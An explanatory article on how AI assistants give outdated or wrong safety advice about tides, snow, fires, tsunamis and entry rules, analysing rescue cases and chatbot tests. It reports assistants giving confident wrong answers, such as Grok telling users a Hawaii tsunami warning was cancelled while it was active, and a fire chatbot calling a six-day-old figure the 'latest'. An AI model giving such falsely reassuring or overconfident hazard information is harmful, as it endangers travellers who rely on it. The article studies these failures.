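# AI assistants and safety advice on hazards that change faster than their knowledge

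## How safety information goes out of date

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible replies to what users type. People use these assistants to plan trips, and many of their questions are about safety, such as whether a mountain pass is clear of snow in June, whether the sea will cover a causeway this afternoon, whether the coast road is open, or whether a country admits holders of a certain passport. Some of the dangers involved hardly change over decades. Others are time-varying hazards, whose presence or severity changes over minutes to months, such as tides, wildfires, snow cover and border closures.

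An answer about a changing hazard can be wrong because it relies on stale information, which was correct when it was written but no longer is. Staleness differs from hallucination, where a model produces a statement that no source ever supported, and it can be harder to catch. A stale trail report has the right place names and distances, and a user who tries to confirm it may well find other web pages of the same age that agree with it.

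The risk of a stale answer depends on where the assistant got the information and on how quickly that kind of information changes.

### Training, retrieved pages and live feeds

A model's own knowledge comes from training on text that its developer collected up to some date, often some months before releasing the model. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers rarely move that date after release because further training can be impractical for a large model and can damage what it already knows.

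Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable. The four models in Anthropic's lineup that day had cutoffs between February 2025 and June 2026, so the oldest was about a year and a half behind. Anthropic has since renewed the lineup, and its *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for a rival model. In early December 2026, these models' knowledge from training is therefore at least five to seven months old, and it will get older while they stay in service. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be about fourteen months old.

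These figures are minimum ages, because a model's information about a particular trail can be older than its cutoff. If a model has a cutoff of June 2026 but the only detailed description of a route in its training data is a blog post from 2019, its knowledge of that route dates from 2019.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives their text to the model along with the user's words. Web search is the common form, and how current its results are depends on settings that the user may never see. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the company's search tool opens live pages by default, but a developer can restrict it to stored copies, and the model may skip the search unless the developer requires it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, uses a stored snapshot of the web by default. OpenAI also sells a version of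 ChatGPT that searches only stored copies, for organisations with strict data rules. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* states that the company does not promise a refresh time for any given page, and that results do not always include when OpenAI made the copy.

Suppose a ranger posts a trail report on Monday, a search company copies it on Wednesday, and the ranger replaces the report on Friday. On Sunday, an assistant that reads the copy gets a report that is six days old, while one that opens the live page gets Friday's report, which is two days old. If the ranger had been on leave all summer, opening the live page would help very little, because the page would be months out of date.

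A live source is a page or data feed that the responsible authority keeps up to date. The US National Weather Service's *NWS CAP User Training* (2023) describes a public interface through which any program can request all alerts now active in, for example, Kansas. Information from such a feed can be only minutes old. OpenAI's search tool also draws on a real-time weather feed from an outside supplier. However, Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guidance page for organisations that publish alerts, suggests removing cancelled, updated or expired alerts from a feed after 24 to 48 hours. A program that treats every alert in such a feed as current could therefore be up to two days behind.

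### How different kinds of hazard information change

Whether six days or six months is too old depends on the subject. It helps to sort hazard information by what makes it change.

- Fixed information describes how bodies and landscapes work: how hypothermia develops, why a gully funnels rockfall. It changes only when science does, and text from ten years ago usually serves.
- Scheduled information, such as tide times and hours of daylight, changes constantly but predictably. A tide table for 14 June stays correct for 14 June; the mistake is to use it on another day.
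- Seasonal information, such as snow on a high pass or the level of a river fed by snowmelt, follows the calendar loosely. Old text gives the usual range, and one year can differ from the next by weeks.
- Event-driven information covers fires, floods, landslides and the closures that follow them. Old text can identify the valleys that tend to flood, but it cannot establish whether one of them is flooding now.
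- Information set by policy, such as entry rules, travel advisories and permit requirements, holds until an authority changes it. The change usually has a date, and sometimes the authority announces it well in advance.

Pęzik and colleagues encountered two of these kinds while building a test of how recent models' knowledge is. They wanted questions that nobody could answer before the news broke, so they excluded items about scheduled events, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which a model can answer without new data. They also asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed intervention. The answer looks fixed but is partly a matter of policy. Lead's effects on the body had not changed, but in February 2024 the European Union had made that level its limit. The model gave guidance based on older, less protective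 American thresholds and expressed no doubt.

Most real questions involve several of these kinds of information. For example, a family might want to cross a mountain pass on the last Saturday of June and camp at the lake beyond. A useful answer has to cover the signs of hypothermia (fixed), the time of sunset (scheduled), the snow on the north side (seasonal), any fire closure (event-driven) and the campsite permit (policy). An assistant relying only on its training can explain hypothermia well, calculate the sunset and give a usual range for the snow. It can't know about this week's closures, and its knowledge of the permit rule may be out of date. It writes all of this in the same fluent prose, and a parent who confirms the hypothermia advice still doesn't know whether the closure information is right.

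### An illustrative formula

A small calculation shows how far apart these kinds of information lie. It is an illustration, and the intervals in it are assumptions chosen for the example, not measurements. Suppose that changes to some piece of information come at random, with an average interval T between them. Cut the age of the information, a, into n short slices. The chance of a change within one slice is a/(nT), so the chance that all n slices pass without a change is (1 − a/(nT))^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

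e^(−a/T)

which is the probability that the information still holds. The last column of the table turns the formula round and gives the age at which that probability has fallen to 95%, which is about T/20.

| Information | Average interval between changes (T) | Age (a) | Chance that it still holds | Age at which the chance is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation status during a fire | 12 hours | 6 days | about 6 in a million | 37 minutes |
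| Trail closure | 90 days | 270 days | 5% | 4.6 days |
| Entry rule | 3 years | 9 months | 78% | 8 weeks |

On these assumptions, evacuation status needs a live feed, because a stored web page with no promised refresh time cannot meet a limit of 37 minutes. A recent page would be enough for the trail. Training is not quite enough for the entry rule. A model that learned the rule in June 2026 would have about an 87% chance of being right in early December, which leaves about a 13% chance that a traveller who relies on it reaches the check-in desk with the wrong information.

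The formula does not fit event-driven information well, because the changes come in bunches. A village may have no evacuation orders for ten years and then four changes in one day, and no single value of T describes both the decade and the day. Policy changes often have a start date that the authority published months before, so a traveller who knows the date does not need probabilities.

An old report can match the present even if conditions have changed since, because a trail that closes can reopen. If every change switches the trail between open and closed, the chance that an old report matches today's status is (1 + e^(−2a/T))/2. For the trail in the table, that chance is just over 50% after 270 days. This is much higher than the 5% chance that nothing has changed, but the report still gives almost no information about whether the trail is open today. The formula also leaves out how much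 harm a mistake would do. A 5% chance of error is acceptable for a campsite's opening hours but not for an evacuation route.

### Last week's tide table

Scheduled hazards fit the formula least well, because information about them does not decay steadily with age. Tides, for example, follow the moon. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, a lunar day lasts 24 hours and 50 minutes and usually brings two high tides, 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, so each tide comes about 50 minutes later than it did the day before. The water takes about 6 hours and 12 minutes to rise from low to high tide.

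Over seven days, tide times shift by 5 hours and 50 minutes, about 22 minutes less than the time between low and high water. If low water was at 10:00 last Saturday, this Saturday high water is at about 9:38 and the next low water is at about 15:50. A walker who relies on last week's time for low water arrives just after high water.

A walker can easily see that error, because the path is under the sea. With tables of other ages, the error can be harder to notice. For example, a causeway might be passable for three hours either side of low water, and a walker might have a twelve-day-old table that puts low water at 10:00. Over twelve days the tide has shifted by ten hours, so that low water now comes at 20:00 and the one before it at 7:35. At 10:00 the causeway is still dry, and the walker expects it to stay dry until 13:00, but the sea will cover it at about 10:35. With a fourteen-day-old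 table, the error shrinks to about 45 minutes. This kind of mistake matters on tidal causeways like the one to Sully Island in south Wales, where a rescue described in the next section took place.

Tides on real coasts are less regular than this arithmetic suggests. Elder points out in *Tide Times Explained*, a guide for walkers from the British mapping agency Ordnance Survey, that tide times vary a good deal from place to place. The range also varies, because spring tides, around new and full moon, rise higher and fall lower than the neap tides in between. A strong onshore wind during an unusually large spring tide can push the sea half a metre or more above its normal high-water level, adding an event-driven hazard to the scheduled one. Some tide tables use Greenwich Mean Time all year, so readers who forget to adjust for summer time will be an hour out. Official times for Britain and Ireland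 are easy to find, since the UK Hydrographic Office publishes them for the next seven days at over 700 ports.

### How authorities date their alerts

For event-driven hazards the nearest equivalent of a tide table is the official alert, a dated message from a responsible authority about a current or expected hazard. Many authorities publish theirs in a shared format, the Common Alerting Protocol, or CAP. It grew out of a US government report of November 2000 that called for one standard method of relaying warnings of every kind. The current version is OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from an international standards body. A CAP message is a short structured text with labelled fields, so a program can read the times without having to interpret prose. These fields determine whether an alert applies now:

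| Field | What it holds | If the sender leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| sent | When the sender issued the message | Not allowed |
| effective | When the information takes effect | Same as the time sent |
| onset | When the event should begin | No stated start |
| expires | When the information lapses | Each recipient sets its own policy |
| status | Actual, Exercise, System, Test or Draft | Not allowed |
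| msgType | Alert, Update or Cancel, plus two codes for replies between systems | Not allowed |

The status field distinguishes drills from emergencies. Only "Actual" calls for action by everyone the message targets, and recipients should disregard a "Test" even if its text describes a tsunami. A message of type "Update" replaces earlier messages, one of type "Cancel" withdraws them, and both list those messages in the "references" field. An assistant that has the first message but not the update will therefore repeat a warning that has already been replaced. Other fields give the area, the severity, the certainty ("Likely" means a probability above roughly 50%) and the urgency ("Expected" means people should act within the next hour).

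An alert's validity period, which runs from its effective time to its expiry, is easy to mistake for the duration of the danger. The National Weather Service (2017), in the guide to its CAP messages, defines "expires" as the time after which the information is stale and nobody should use it. Its forecasters update or cancel an alert by then. The agency added a separate field, "eventEndingTime", for the expected end of the storm or flood. The sample expiry in the guide is 9:30 on 30 May 2012. In a later version of the documentation, NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, gives 13:30 on the same day as the sample end of the event. If both belonged to one alert, a program that read only the expiry would treat the danger as past at 9:30, four hours too early. The expiry means that the message has lapsed and a newer one should exist.

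The guide cautions that "expire" in an alert's plain-language text may not mean the same as the "expires" field, so a language model that reads the text and a program that reads the fields may get different end times from the same alert.

Publishers also end alerts in different ways. Google recommends letting an alert expire at its stated time. Its second choice is an update with the response type "All Clear", and its last is a "Cancel" message. Under the Weather Service's guide, "Cancel" is only for alerts sent by mistake. When a hazard passes, the agency sets the urgency to "Past", so a program that waits for a cancellation won't register that the hazard has passed. Weather Service alerts for hurricanes, tsunamis and some long floods omit the event's end time because they stand until further notice. Someone with a saved copy of such an alert can find out when the danger ends only by checking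 the live source.

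## Reports of rescues and failed trips

Since 2025, rescue teams and travellers have described trips that went wrong after people planned them with an AI assistant. The causes vary, although news coverage tends to blame all of these incidents on people believing a chatbot that was wrong. Some answers may have relied on outdated information, and others contained information that had never been right. In several of the best-known cases, the information was reasonable but people misjudged it or the mountain. The remedy depends on the cause, because a live source can correct an old closure notice but can't make a tired climber turn back on time.

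### Sully Island and the time of low water

Sully Island is a rocky outcrop off south Wales that people reach on foot by a causeway, which the sea covers at high tide. The tidal range there is about 50 feet, and the water can come over the causeway at up to eight miles per hour. In *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*, Tangermann retells a WalesOnline news story about two swimmers who went out to the island after ChatGPT gave them a low tide time of 9:30 a.m. As they tried to wade back, the owner of a shoreside restaurant saw the danger and shouted at them through a megaphone to turn round. Nobody died, and a spokesperson for the RNLI, the charity that runs Britain's lifeboats, said such early warnings had almost certainly saved lives.

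The BBC looked into the case in December 2025. ChatGPT had given a time that was wrong by two hours. When the BBC repeated the question, ChatGPT made the same error, then gave an answer that was wrong by five hours. An academic blamed the way the model reads tables rather than outdated information.

That explanation is plausible, because tide times are known in advance and a correct table stays accurate for the dates it covers. The table is a grid of days and times, with high and low water mixed together, so there are many ways to pick the wrong cell. Tides shift by about 50 minutes a day, so a time taken from two rows away is wrong by about 1 hour 40 minutes, from three rows away by 2 hours 30 minutes, and from six rows away by five hours. Confusing high water with low gives an error of about six hours, while forgetting to adjust for summer time gives only one hour. Small slips in reading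 a current table can therefore produce errors as large as the ones the BBC found, though this doesn't identify the mistake ChatGPT made.

If a causeway is clear for three hours either side of low water, walkers who trust a low-water time that is two hours too late have only one hour after that time to get back, instead of the three they expect.

Better information was available from the free official tide times and from traffic lights at the causeway, which show when it is safe to cross, as the RNLI reminded visitors after an earlier rescue. But even an assistant that read the tide table correctly could leave visitors stranded if it gave only the time of low water. Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide* describes two women who checked the tide times and did everything the local lifeboat crew would usually advise. The sea still cut them off because the tide was unusually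 high that day.

### Snow above Lions Bay

On 20 April 2025, two hikers who had planned their trip with ChatGPT and Google Maps met snow and got into difficulty on the trail up Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver, Canada. Landymore, writing for the online magazine Futurism, reports that they were wearing flat-soled sneakers. Volunteers from Lions Bay Search and Rescue brought them boots and ski poles and walked them down. The team said in The Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025) that conditions change fast with elevation and that the mountains still had plenty of snow and ice.

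Of all the mountain incidents here, this one looks most like a case of stale information. Most people walk a trail like this in summer, so most descriptions of it probably describe summer conditions. A description that is accurate for July can be dangerous in April. However, the team's statement does not include what the hikers asked or what ChatGPT replied. The model may have left out the snow, or it may have mentioned snow in a list of cautions that the hikers skipped. The hikers may never have given it the date. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and only the first two concern the content of the answer.

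Preventing the rescue also wouldn't have required a live source. High ground near Vancouver can have snow in April, a seasonal pattern that a model learns in training. A general warning about snow would have been enough to get the hikers to change their shoes, although a current report would also have shown how deep the snow was and where it began.

### Sixteen hours on Mount Shasta

The case with the fullest timeline happened on Mount Shasta, a volcano in northern California. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), three novices camped at 8,400 feet on the Clear Creek route on Saturday 29 August 2026. They left for the summit with daypacks at 3:00 on Sunday morning and reached it at about 19:00. An hour into the descent, in the dark, they phoned the sheriff's dispatchers for directions. Later that night one of them fell and injured a knee, and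 the group then strayed into Mud Creek Canyon, a steep drainage where people who lost the Clear Creek route have died. They spent the rest of the night there, and rangers reached them in the morning.

The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's assistant, for the route and the packing list. The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office called that reliance a "critical misstep" and said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, especially once a planned eight-hour ascent turned into a trip that took several days.

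The times in that account point to a different main cause. An eight-hour climb starting at 3:00 would have put the party on top at 11:00, an hour before the sheriff's office says climbers should turn back if they haven't reached the summit, so the plan followed the safety rule. But by noon the party had been climbing for nine hours, was already behind schedule and had another seven hours to go. They could see this from their own watches, and more recent information about the mountain would not have added much.

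The food advice deserves more criticism. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that Gemini recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats take too long to digest. That is a common tip for a few hours of hard exercise, but it makes less sense on a mountain where an injury can mean a night outdoors, since fat holds about twice as much energy per gram as carbohydrates. If the advice was wrong, outdated knowledge was not the cause, because the way the body uses food doesn't change.

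Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was milder than the sheriff's office. "It wasn't terrible information," he told the station, adding that the men had poor mountain sense and made some bad decisions. In an interview with Peterson (2026) for *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, he gave the three some credit for trying to do research, since plenty of climbers do none. He also thought that they had "turned their brains off". If he is right, any single statement did less harm than the confidence the men took from a tidy plan, because they could not tell when it had failed.

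Meyers had met two other visitors with AI advice that year, neither of whom needed rescuing. A man at a trailhead was carrying an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Outdated knowledge doesn't explain that error, since such features stay in place. A woman had pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that ChatGPT had told her she could camp there. ChatGPT's answer may have been correct before a rule change, or it may have been made up. Either way, she trusted the chatbot over a sign that showed the current rule.

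### A wrong turn and a misunderstood forecast

On the first weekend of October 2026, a helicopter crew lifted a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain, north of Vancouver. He was on the Widowmaker Arete, a steep ridge where climbers normally use ropes. The first reports blamed Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route*, Haro (2026) wrote that the teenager had asked Claude for a route at the top of the gondola and that it had sent him far off course.

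Two days later the same writer published the teenager's own account in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026). The boy says he had spent three days working out the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, and had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. On the mountain he accidentally turned onto an unmarked route and kept going until the rock was too steep and smooth to continue.

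The sources still disagree about how much Claude contributed. A Chinese summary of a New York Times story, 凤凰网's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), says the teenager used Claude to look for a new way up a mountain he had climbed before, and mistook the arête for Crown Couloir, the gully he meant to climb. The sources also disagree about whether it happened on 3 or 4 October. But the accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that he got into trouble by leaving his intended route. Even in the first version, the route attributed to Claude went through Crown Couloir. Whether anyone should have suggested the couloir to a 16-year-old on his own is a fair question, but the answer does not depend on how recent the information was.

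Walkers on Cader Idris in Wales during Storm Amy, in October 2025, had a correct and current forecast of 60 mph winds, but they did not know what that meant for someone on a mountain. The force of wind on a body grows with the square of its speed, so a 60 mph wind pushes four times as hard as a 30 mph one. This is textbook physics that any current model could have explained from training alone. Later, when the walkers were in trouble, they asked an AI and it told them how to get help.

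A rescue in the Chinese province of Zhejiang in August 2026 involved the opposite problem. The OECD's *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026) reports that a man from Suzhou climbed Tonggongjian peak on the recommendation of a chatbot, which did not warn him about the difficulty of the route or the equipment he would need. He hurt himself, got stuck and waited hours for rescuers. The entry is a machine-written summary of news reports, so its account of the cause deserves less weight than a ranger's. If the summary is accurate, the chatbot's answer was already incomplete when it was given.

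### Closed ropeways and missed flights

Travel cases seldom involve rescuers, but they show similar problems with timetables and entry rules. In autumn 2025 the BBC reported on tourists who had relied on an AI and set out for landmarks that do not exist. It also described a couple who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. ChatGPT told them the last ropeway down was at 17:30, but it had already closed when they got to the station, and they were stuck at the top. The error could have come from another season's timetable or from a guess, and the couple could not tell which from the answer.

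The most widely shared case involving entry rules was a video from August 2025, in which a Spanish traveller explained in tears that she had missed a flight to Puerto Rico. She had asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa, and it had told her no. This was strictly correct, since Puerto Rico is a US territory and Spanish citizens can visit the United States for a short stay without a visa. But they do need an electronic travel authorisation, which has been compulsory since January 2009. A rule that old was in every chatbot's training data, so outdated knowledge cannot explain the mistake. ChatGPT answered only the question about a visa, while the airline also required the authorisation.

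The table sorts the incidents by most likely cause. "Never right" means that the assistant gave information that was wrong or invented, rather than out of date.

| Incident | What went wrong | Most likely cause | Would a live source have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sully Island | Low water two hours out | Never right; table misread | Yes, official tide times or the lights |
| Unnecessary Mountain | Snow, unsuitable shoes | Possibly stale | Yes, but general seasonal advice was enough |
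| Mount Shasta, summit party | Slow climb, no turn at noon, too little food and water | Mostly misjudgement | Probably not |
| Mount Shasta, map | Features on the wrong side of a mountain | Never right | An ordinary map was enough |
| Mount Shasta, tent | Camping in a prohibited area | Stale or never right | Yes, and the sign was one |
| Crown Mountain | Wrong turn onto a climbing route | Misjudgement | No |
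| Cader Idris | Walkers did not understand the wind forecast | Misjudgement | No, they had one |
| Tonggongjian | No warning of difficulty | Incomplete answer | A route guide was enough |
| Mount Misen | Wrong time for the last ropeway | Stale or never right | Yes |
| Puerto Rico | No travel authorisation | Incomplete answer | Yes, the official entry rules |

Old information is a possible cause in three of the ten cases and an established cause in none. The cases therefore support the worry about knowledge cutoffs less than the headlines might suggest, partly because the evidence is limited. To establish that an answer was out of date, an investigator needs the question, the reply, the date of the information behind the reply and the conditions on the day. Often the only record of the question and reply is on a hiker's phone. Wrong answers about an event in progress, like those that chatbots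 gave during the tsunami of July 2025, are easier to date, and the next section covers them.

Stale information is also hard to notice when it does no harm. For example, a hiker may read an old report that a trail is open. If the trail closed last week but reopened yesterday, the hiker won't find out that the report was right only by luck.

### How a rescue becomes an AI story

These incidents reach the news only if the trip goes wrong, somebody mentions the AI, and the rescuers or a reporter think that detail is worth repeating. An incident can therefore be reported even if the AI played no part in causing it.

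On the Friday evening before the Unnecessary Mountain rescue, the same Lions Bay team went to Brunswick Mountain, where hikers without mountaineering gear were stuck on steep snow near the summit. One of them had wandered down a remote creek, alone and with a dead phone. Teams flew to the summit just before sunset and did not have everyone out until 1:00 a.m. By most measures this was the more serious call, yet The Squamish Reporter put it in the last paragraph of a story whose headline was about ChatGPT. Two weeks later, a 17-year-old died after falling down a gully in the Lions Bay area. The RCMP (2025) notice about that death contains nothing about how the two hikers had planned their day.

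Mount Shasta has a similar pair of incidents. A year before the Gemini rescue, two climbers went up the same Clear Creek route with a storm in the forecast. The U.S. Forest Service's *Mount Shasta Wilderness 2025 Search & Rescue Incident Narratives* reports that the men did not know the terrain, had no proper wet-weather gear and ignored symptoms of altitude illness and extreme fatigue. They separated on the way down, and one of them fell, lay out in the storm overnight and later died of the effects of hypothermia. The mistakes were much the same as in the Gemini rescue, with a worse result, but no AI use was reported. The rangers' list of contributing causes covers weather, clothing and fatigue thoroughly but does not cover where the climbers got their information, so they may or may not have used a chatbot.

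The tide was already cutting people off at Sully Island before swimmers there got the wrong time from ChatGPT. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, the RNLI described several callouts a year to people stranded there. In a survey described in Bangor University's *Warning to beach goers about the threat of tidal cut off*, 15% of the public had some experience of tidal cut-off.

Errors in digital maps have also led to rescues. In 2023, a hiker near Vancouver needed rescuing after following a trail on Google Maps that did not exist. *A Hiker Is Lucky to Be Alive After Following a Fake Trail* reports that this was the second such rescue on Mount Fromme in two months. The trail disappeared from the app after the publicity. A chatbot's mistake is harder to remove because there is no shared map to correct, and the next person who asks may get a different answer.

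Retellings of cases that involve AI tend to simplify the cause. The full headline of CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* (2026) blames "incorrect AI information", but the ranger who knew the mountain thought the information was not terrible. Tangermann (2026) blamed AI for the Crown Mountain case in the title *Teenage AI Meat Proxy Stranded on "Widowmaker" Mountain After Following AI Instructions*, and the teenager's denial came out only after the story had spread. People who read only the early coverage have a false impression of that case.

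The simplified versions can then end up in datasets. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on the Shasta case, *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), is again a machine-written summary. It attributes the party's injury and rescue to inadequate advice on supplies and route and to overreliance on AI. Counting such entries mostly measures news coverage, so it is a poor way to tell whether AI is making the outdoors more dangerous.

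Cases can also go unreported, because rescuers may not ask how the trip was planned and a hiker with a broken ankle may not mention it. The published incidents could be a small part of the true number, or they could be most of it and include several where the AI was incidental.

### Rescue counts and the missing denominator

If AI advice were causing many accidents, rescue totals might rise as more people used it. Use does seem to be growing. Chip Jenkins, the superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information had gone from zero to 26% over the past year. The zero is hard to take literally, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by 2025, and part of the jump may come from a change in what the park asked or recorded. The 26%, which is a large share, is more believable.

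There has been no corresponding rise in rescues. Meyers's office on Mount Shasta averages about a dozen rescues a year, and in October he expected 2026 to be an average year. Search and rescue calls in Wyoming for 2026 stood at 312, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024.

The Wyoming figure covers only part of a year. Peterson's article appeared in late October, when about 81% of the year had gone. If calls arrived evenly, 312 by then would mean about 386 by the end of December, which is well below 2025 and slightly above 2024. If autumn is quieter than summer, the total will be lower. The fall from 2025 could also be a return to normal, because that year was exceptional in at least one part of the state. The rescue team in Teton County, which includes much of Grand Teton, answered more calls than ever before in the twelve months to November 2025, according to Teton County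 SAR (2026). At most, these figures support the conclusion that AI has not caused an increase large enough to stand out.

An increase in rescues on Mount Shasta would have to be very large to stand out. If rescues happen independently and average 12 a year, chance alone will produce 19 or more in about 4% of years. AI would have to add about seven rescues, an increase of more than half, before a single year's total looked unusual. The one rescue in 2026 that involved AI is too small an addition to detect this way. The average is also uncertain. The U.S. Forest Service counted 11 incidents in 2022 and gave a running average of 20 since 1992, and its report for 2024 gave 19 missions a year, though these may not be counts of quite the same thing as Meyers's dozen.

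These reports do not show how many trips went well. The U.S. Forest Service estimates that 5,000 to 6,000 people tried to climb Mount Shasta in the 2025 season and that about half of them reached the top. There were a dozen rescues, or about one for every 420 to 500 climbers. Nobody has counted how many of the climbers who were not rescued had asked a chatbot what to pack.

A calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the share of all climbers who plan with AI, and s the share of rescues that involve such climbers. The risk to AI users, relative to everyone else, is

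R = s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s))

No figure for p exists for Mount Shasta, so the table uses the 26% from Grand Teton, which describes visitors in general. The results show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of the real risk.

| Rescues involving AI users, out of 12 | Relative risk (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.0 |

The published incidents do not show whether AI advice makes people safer or less safe on average. If the single known case is the only one, climbers who use AI run about a quarter of the risk of those who don't. If rescuers failed to learn about AI use in just four other cases, the same calculation gives twice the risk.

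Even a reliable value of R would reflect both the effect of the advice and the kind of person who asks for it. Novices may be more likely to ask a chatbot, and they probably get into trouble more often with or without one. Isolating the effect of the advice requires knowing what they would have done otherwise. Some would have phoned the ranger station, and others would have set off with no plan. Rescue logs also leave out some of the people the advice helped, such as a beginner who asks about Clear Creek, learns about the noon deadline and decides to go somewhere easier.

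Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Rescue teams could ask every party how it had planned the trip, and rangers could ask climbers at the trailhead the same question on ordinary days. If 26% of climbers use AI and it doubles their risk of needing rescue, about 41% of rescues should involve AI users. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 70 rescues to distinguish that from no effect. Collecting that many would take almost six years on Mount Shasta alone, but about ten weeks across Wyoming at its 2024 rate.

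## Tests of chatbots in public use

People who deliberately test a chatbot can save the question and the reply, which rescue reports seldom include, and compare the reply with what the authorities were publishing at the time. The BBC did this on a small scale when it repeated the Sully Island tide question. Others have tested public chatbots on a wildfire, an earthquake and thousands of news questions, and ordinary users did much the same without planning to during a tsunami in 2025. Most of these systems could search the web or read an agency's own pages, so they could get information newer than their knowledge cutoff. They still gave some answers that were outdated and some that had never been true.

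### The Pacific tsunami of July 2025

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. It was the largest since the Fukushima earthquake of 2011, according to Businger (2025). Within 80 minutes, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii. While the warning was in force, Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the authorities had cancelled it. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) describes this error and large numbers of AI-generated tsunami videos, many of which drew millions of views.

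| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | Earthquake off Kamchatka |
| 2:43 p.m. | Tsunami warning for all of Hawaii, with waves of 3 to 10 feet expected in exposed harbours |
| 3:23 p.m. | Time at which, according to Grok, the authorities cancelled the warning |
| 3:27 p.m. | Grok gives a correct answer |
| After 10:30 p.m. | The authorities downgrade the warning |
| 30 July | The state announces the all-clear |

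The cancellation time Grok gave was 40 minutes after the real warning and more than seven hours before the real downgrade. Its answer was false reassurance, meaning that it said or implied there was no hazard while an official alert was active. The threat formally ended only the next day, with the Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025). Big waves never overwhelmed Hawaii, but nobody on a beach at 3:23 p.m. could have known that they wouldn't.

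The earthquake had happened less than two hours earlier, so old training data cannot explain the mistake. Grok either based what it told users about the warning on pages and posts it had just fetched, or guessed. The right information was also available, since Grok gave a correct answer at 3:27.

A system with live access has to run a search, find pages about the right event, pick the newest, match them to the user's location and then follow them when it writes the reply. That July, it could have gone wrong at most of these steps. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) in northern California describes two earlier earthquakes that month, one south of the Alaska Peninsula on 16 July and one off Kamchatka four days later. Both triggered tsunami alerts and evacuations. A search for news of a cancelled Kamchatka tsunami alert could therefore have returned an accurate report about the wrong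 earthquake.

A chatbot could also use a current message that applied to a different coast. The National Tsunami Warning Center (2025) issued numbered messages for Alaska and the west coast of North America, and referred readers elsewhere to the Pacific center. Each message remained in effect until further notice, but an update was due within 60 minutes, so an hour-old copy could be out of date. No published account establishes which of these problems, if any, misled Grok.

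People also complained that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had given wrong information about the warnings. Such a complaint is evidence that a summary appeared at least once, but not of how many people got it. There is some evidence that these summaries are weaker than full chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the summaries above search results did worse. However, a system could be good at handling propaganda and bad at handling changing alerts, or the reverse.

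### A fire agency's own chatbot

An agency that builds its own chatbot can avoid much of this because it controls the pages the chatbot uses. The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection, or Cal Fire, offers one that draws its answers from the agency's main website and its fire-preparation site. In May 2025 the governor's office promoted it as a source of "near-real-time emergency information".

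The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* describes a test of that chatbot by reporters at CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. They asked whether the Ranch Fire, a 4,293-acre fire in San Bernardino County, was contained. Containment is the share of a fire's edge that crews have enclosed with a control line. The chatbot replied that the fire was 50% contained as of the "latest" update, on 10 June. That figure was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained.

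The reply included the information's date, so a careful reader could have worked out how old it was, but the word "latest" made that check seem unnecessary. The error was on the safe side because it made the fire look less controlled than it was. Early in a fire, the same delay could make the danger look smaller than it is, because a six-day-old page might not mention the fire at all.

CalMatters found that the chatbot could not tell users which evacuation orders were in effect. When asked who issues the orders, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes said it did not know. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to answer questions about evacuations. He said that if a fire had no evacuations, the chatbot should reply that there don't appear to be any.

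That reply is only safe if the chatbot has a current list of evacuation orders to check. Without one, it would be treating missing information as evidence that there are no orders. A broadcaster in Georgia caught Perplexity, a general-purpose assistant, making this mistake on another subject. Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the site he had not. The example appears in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

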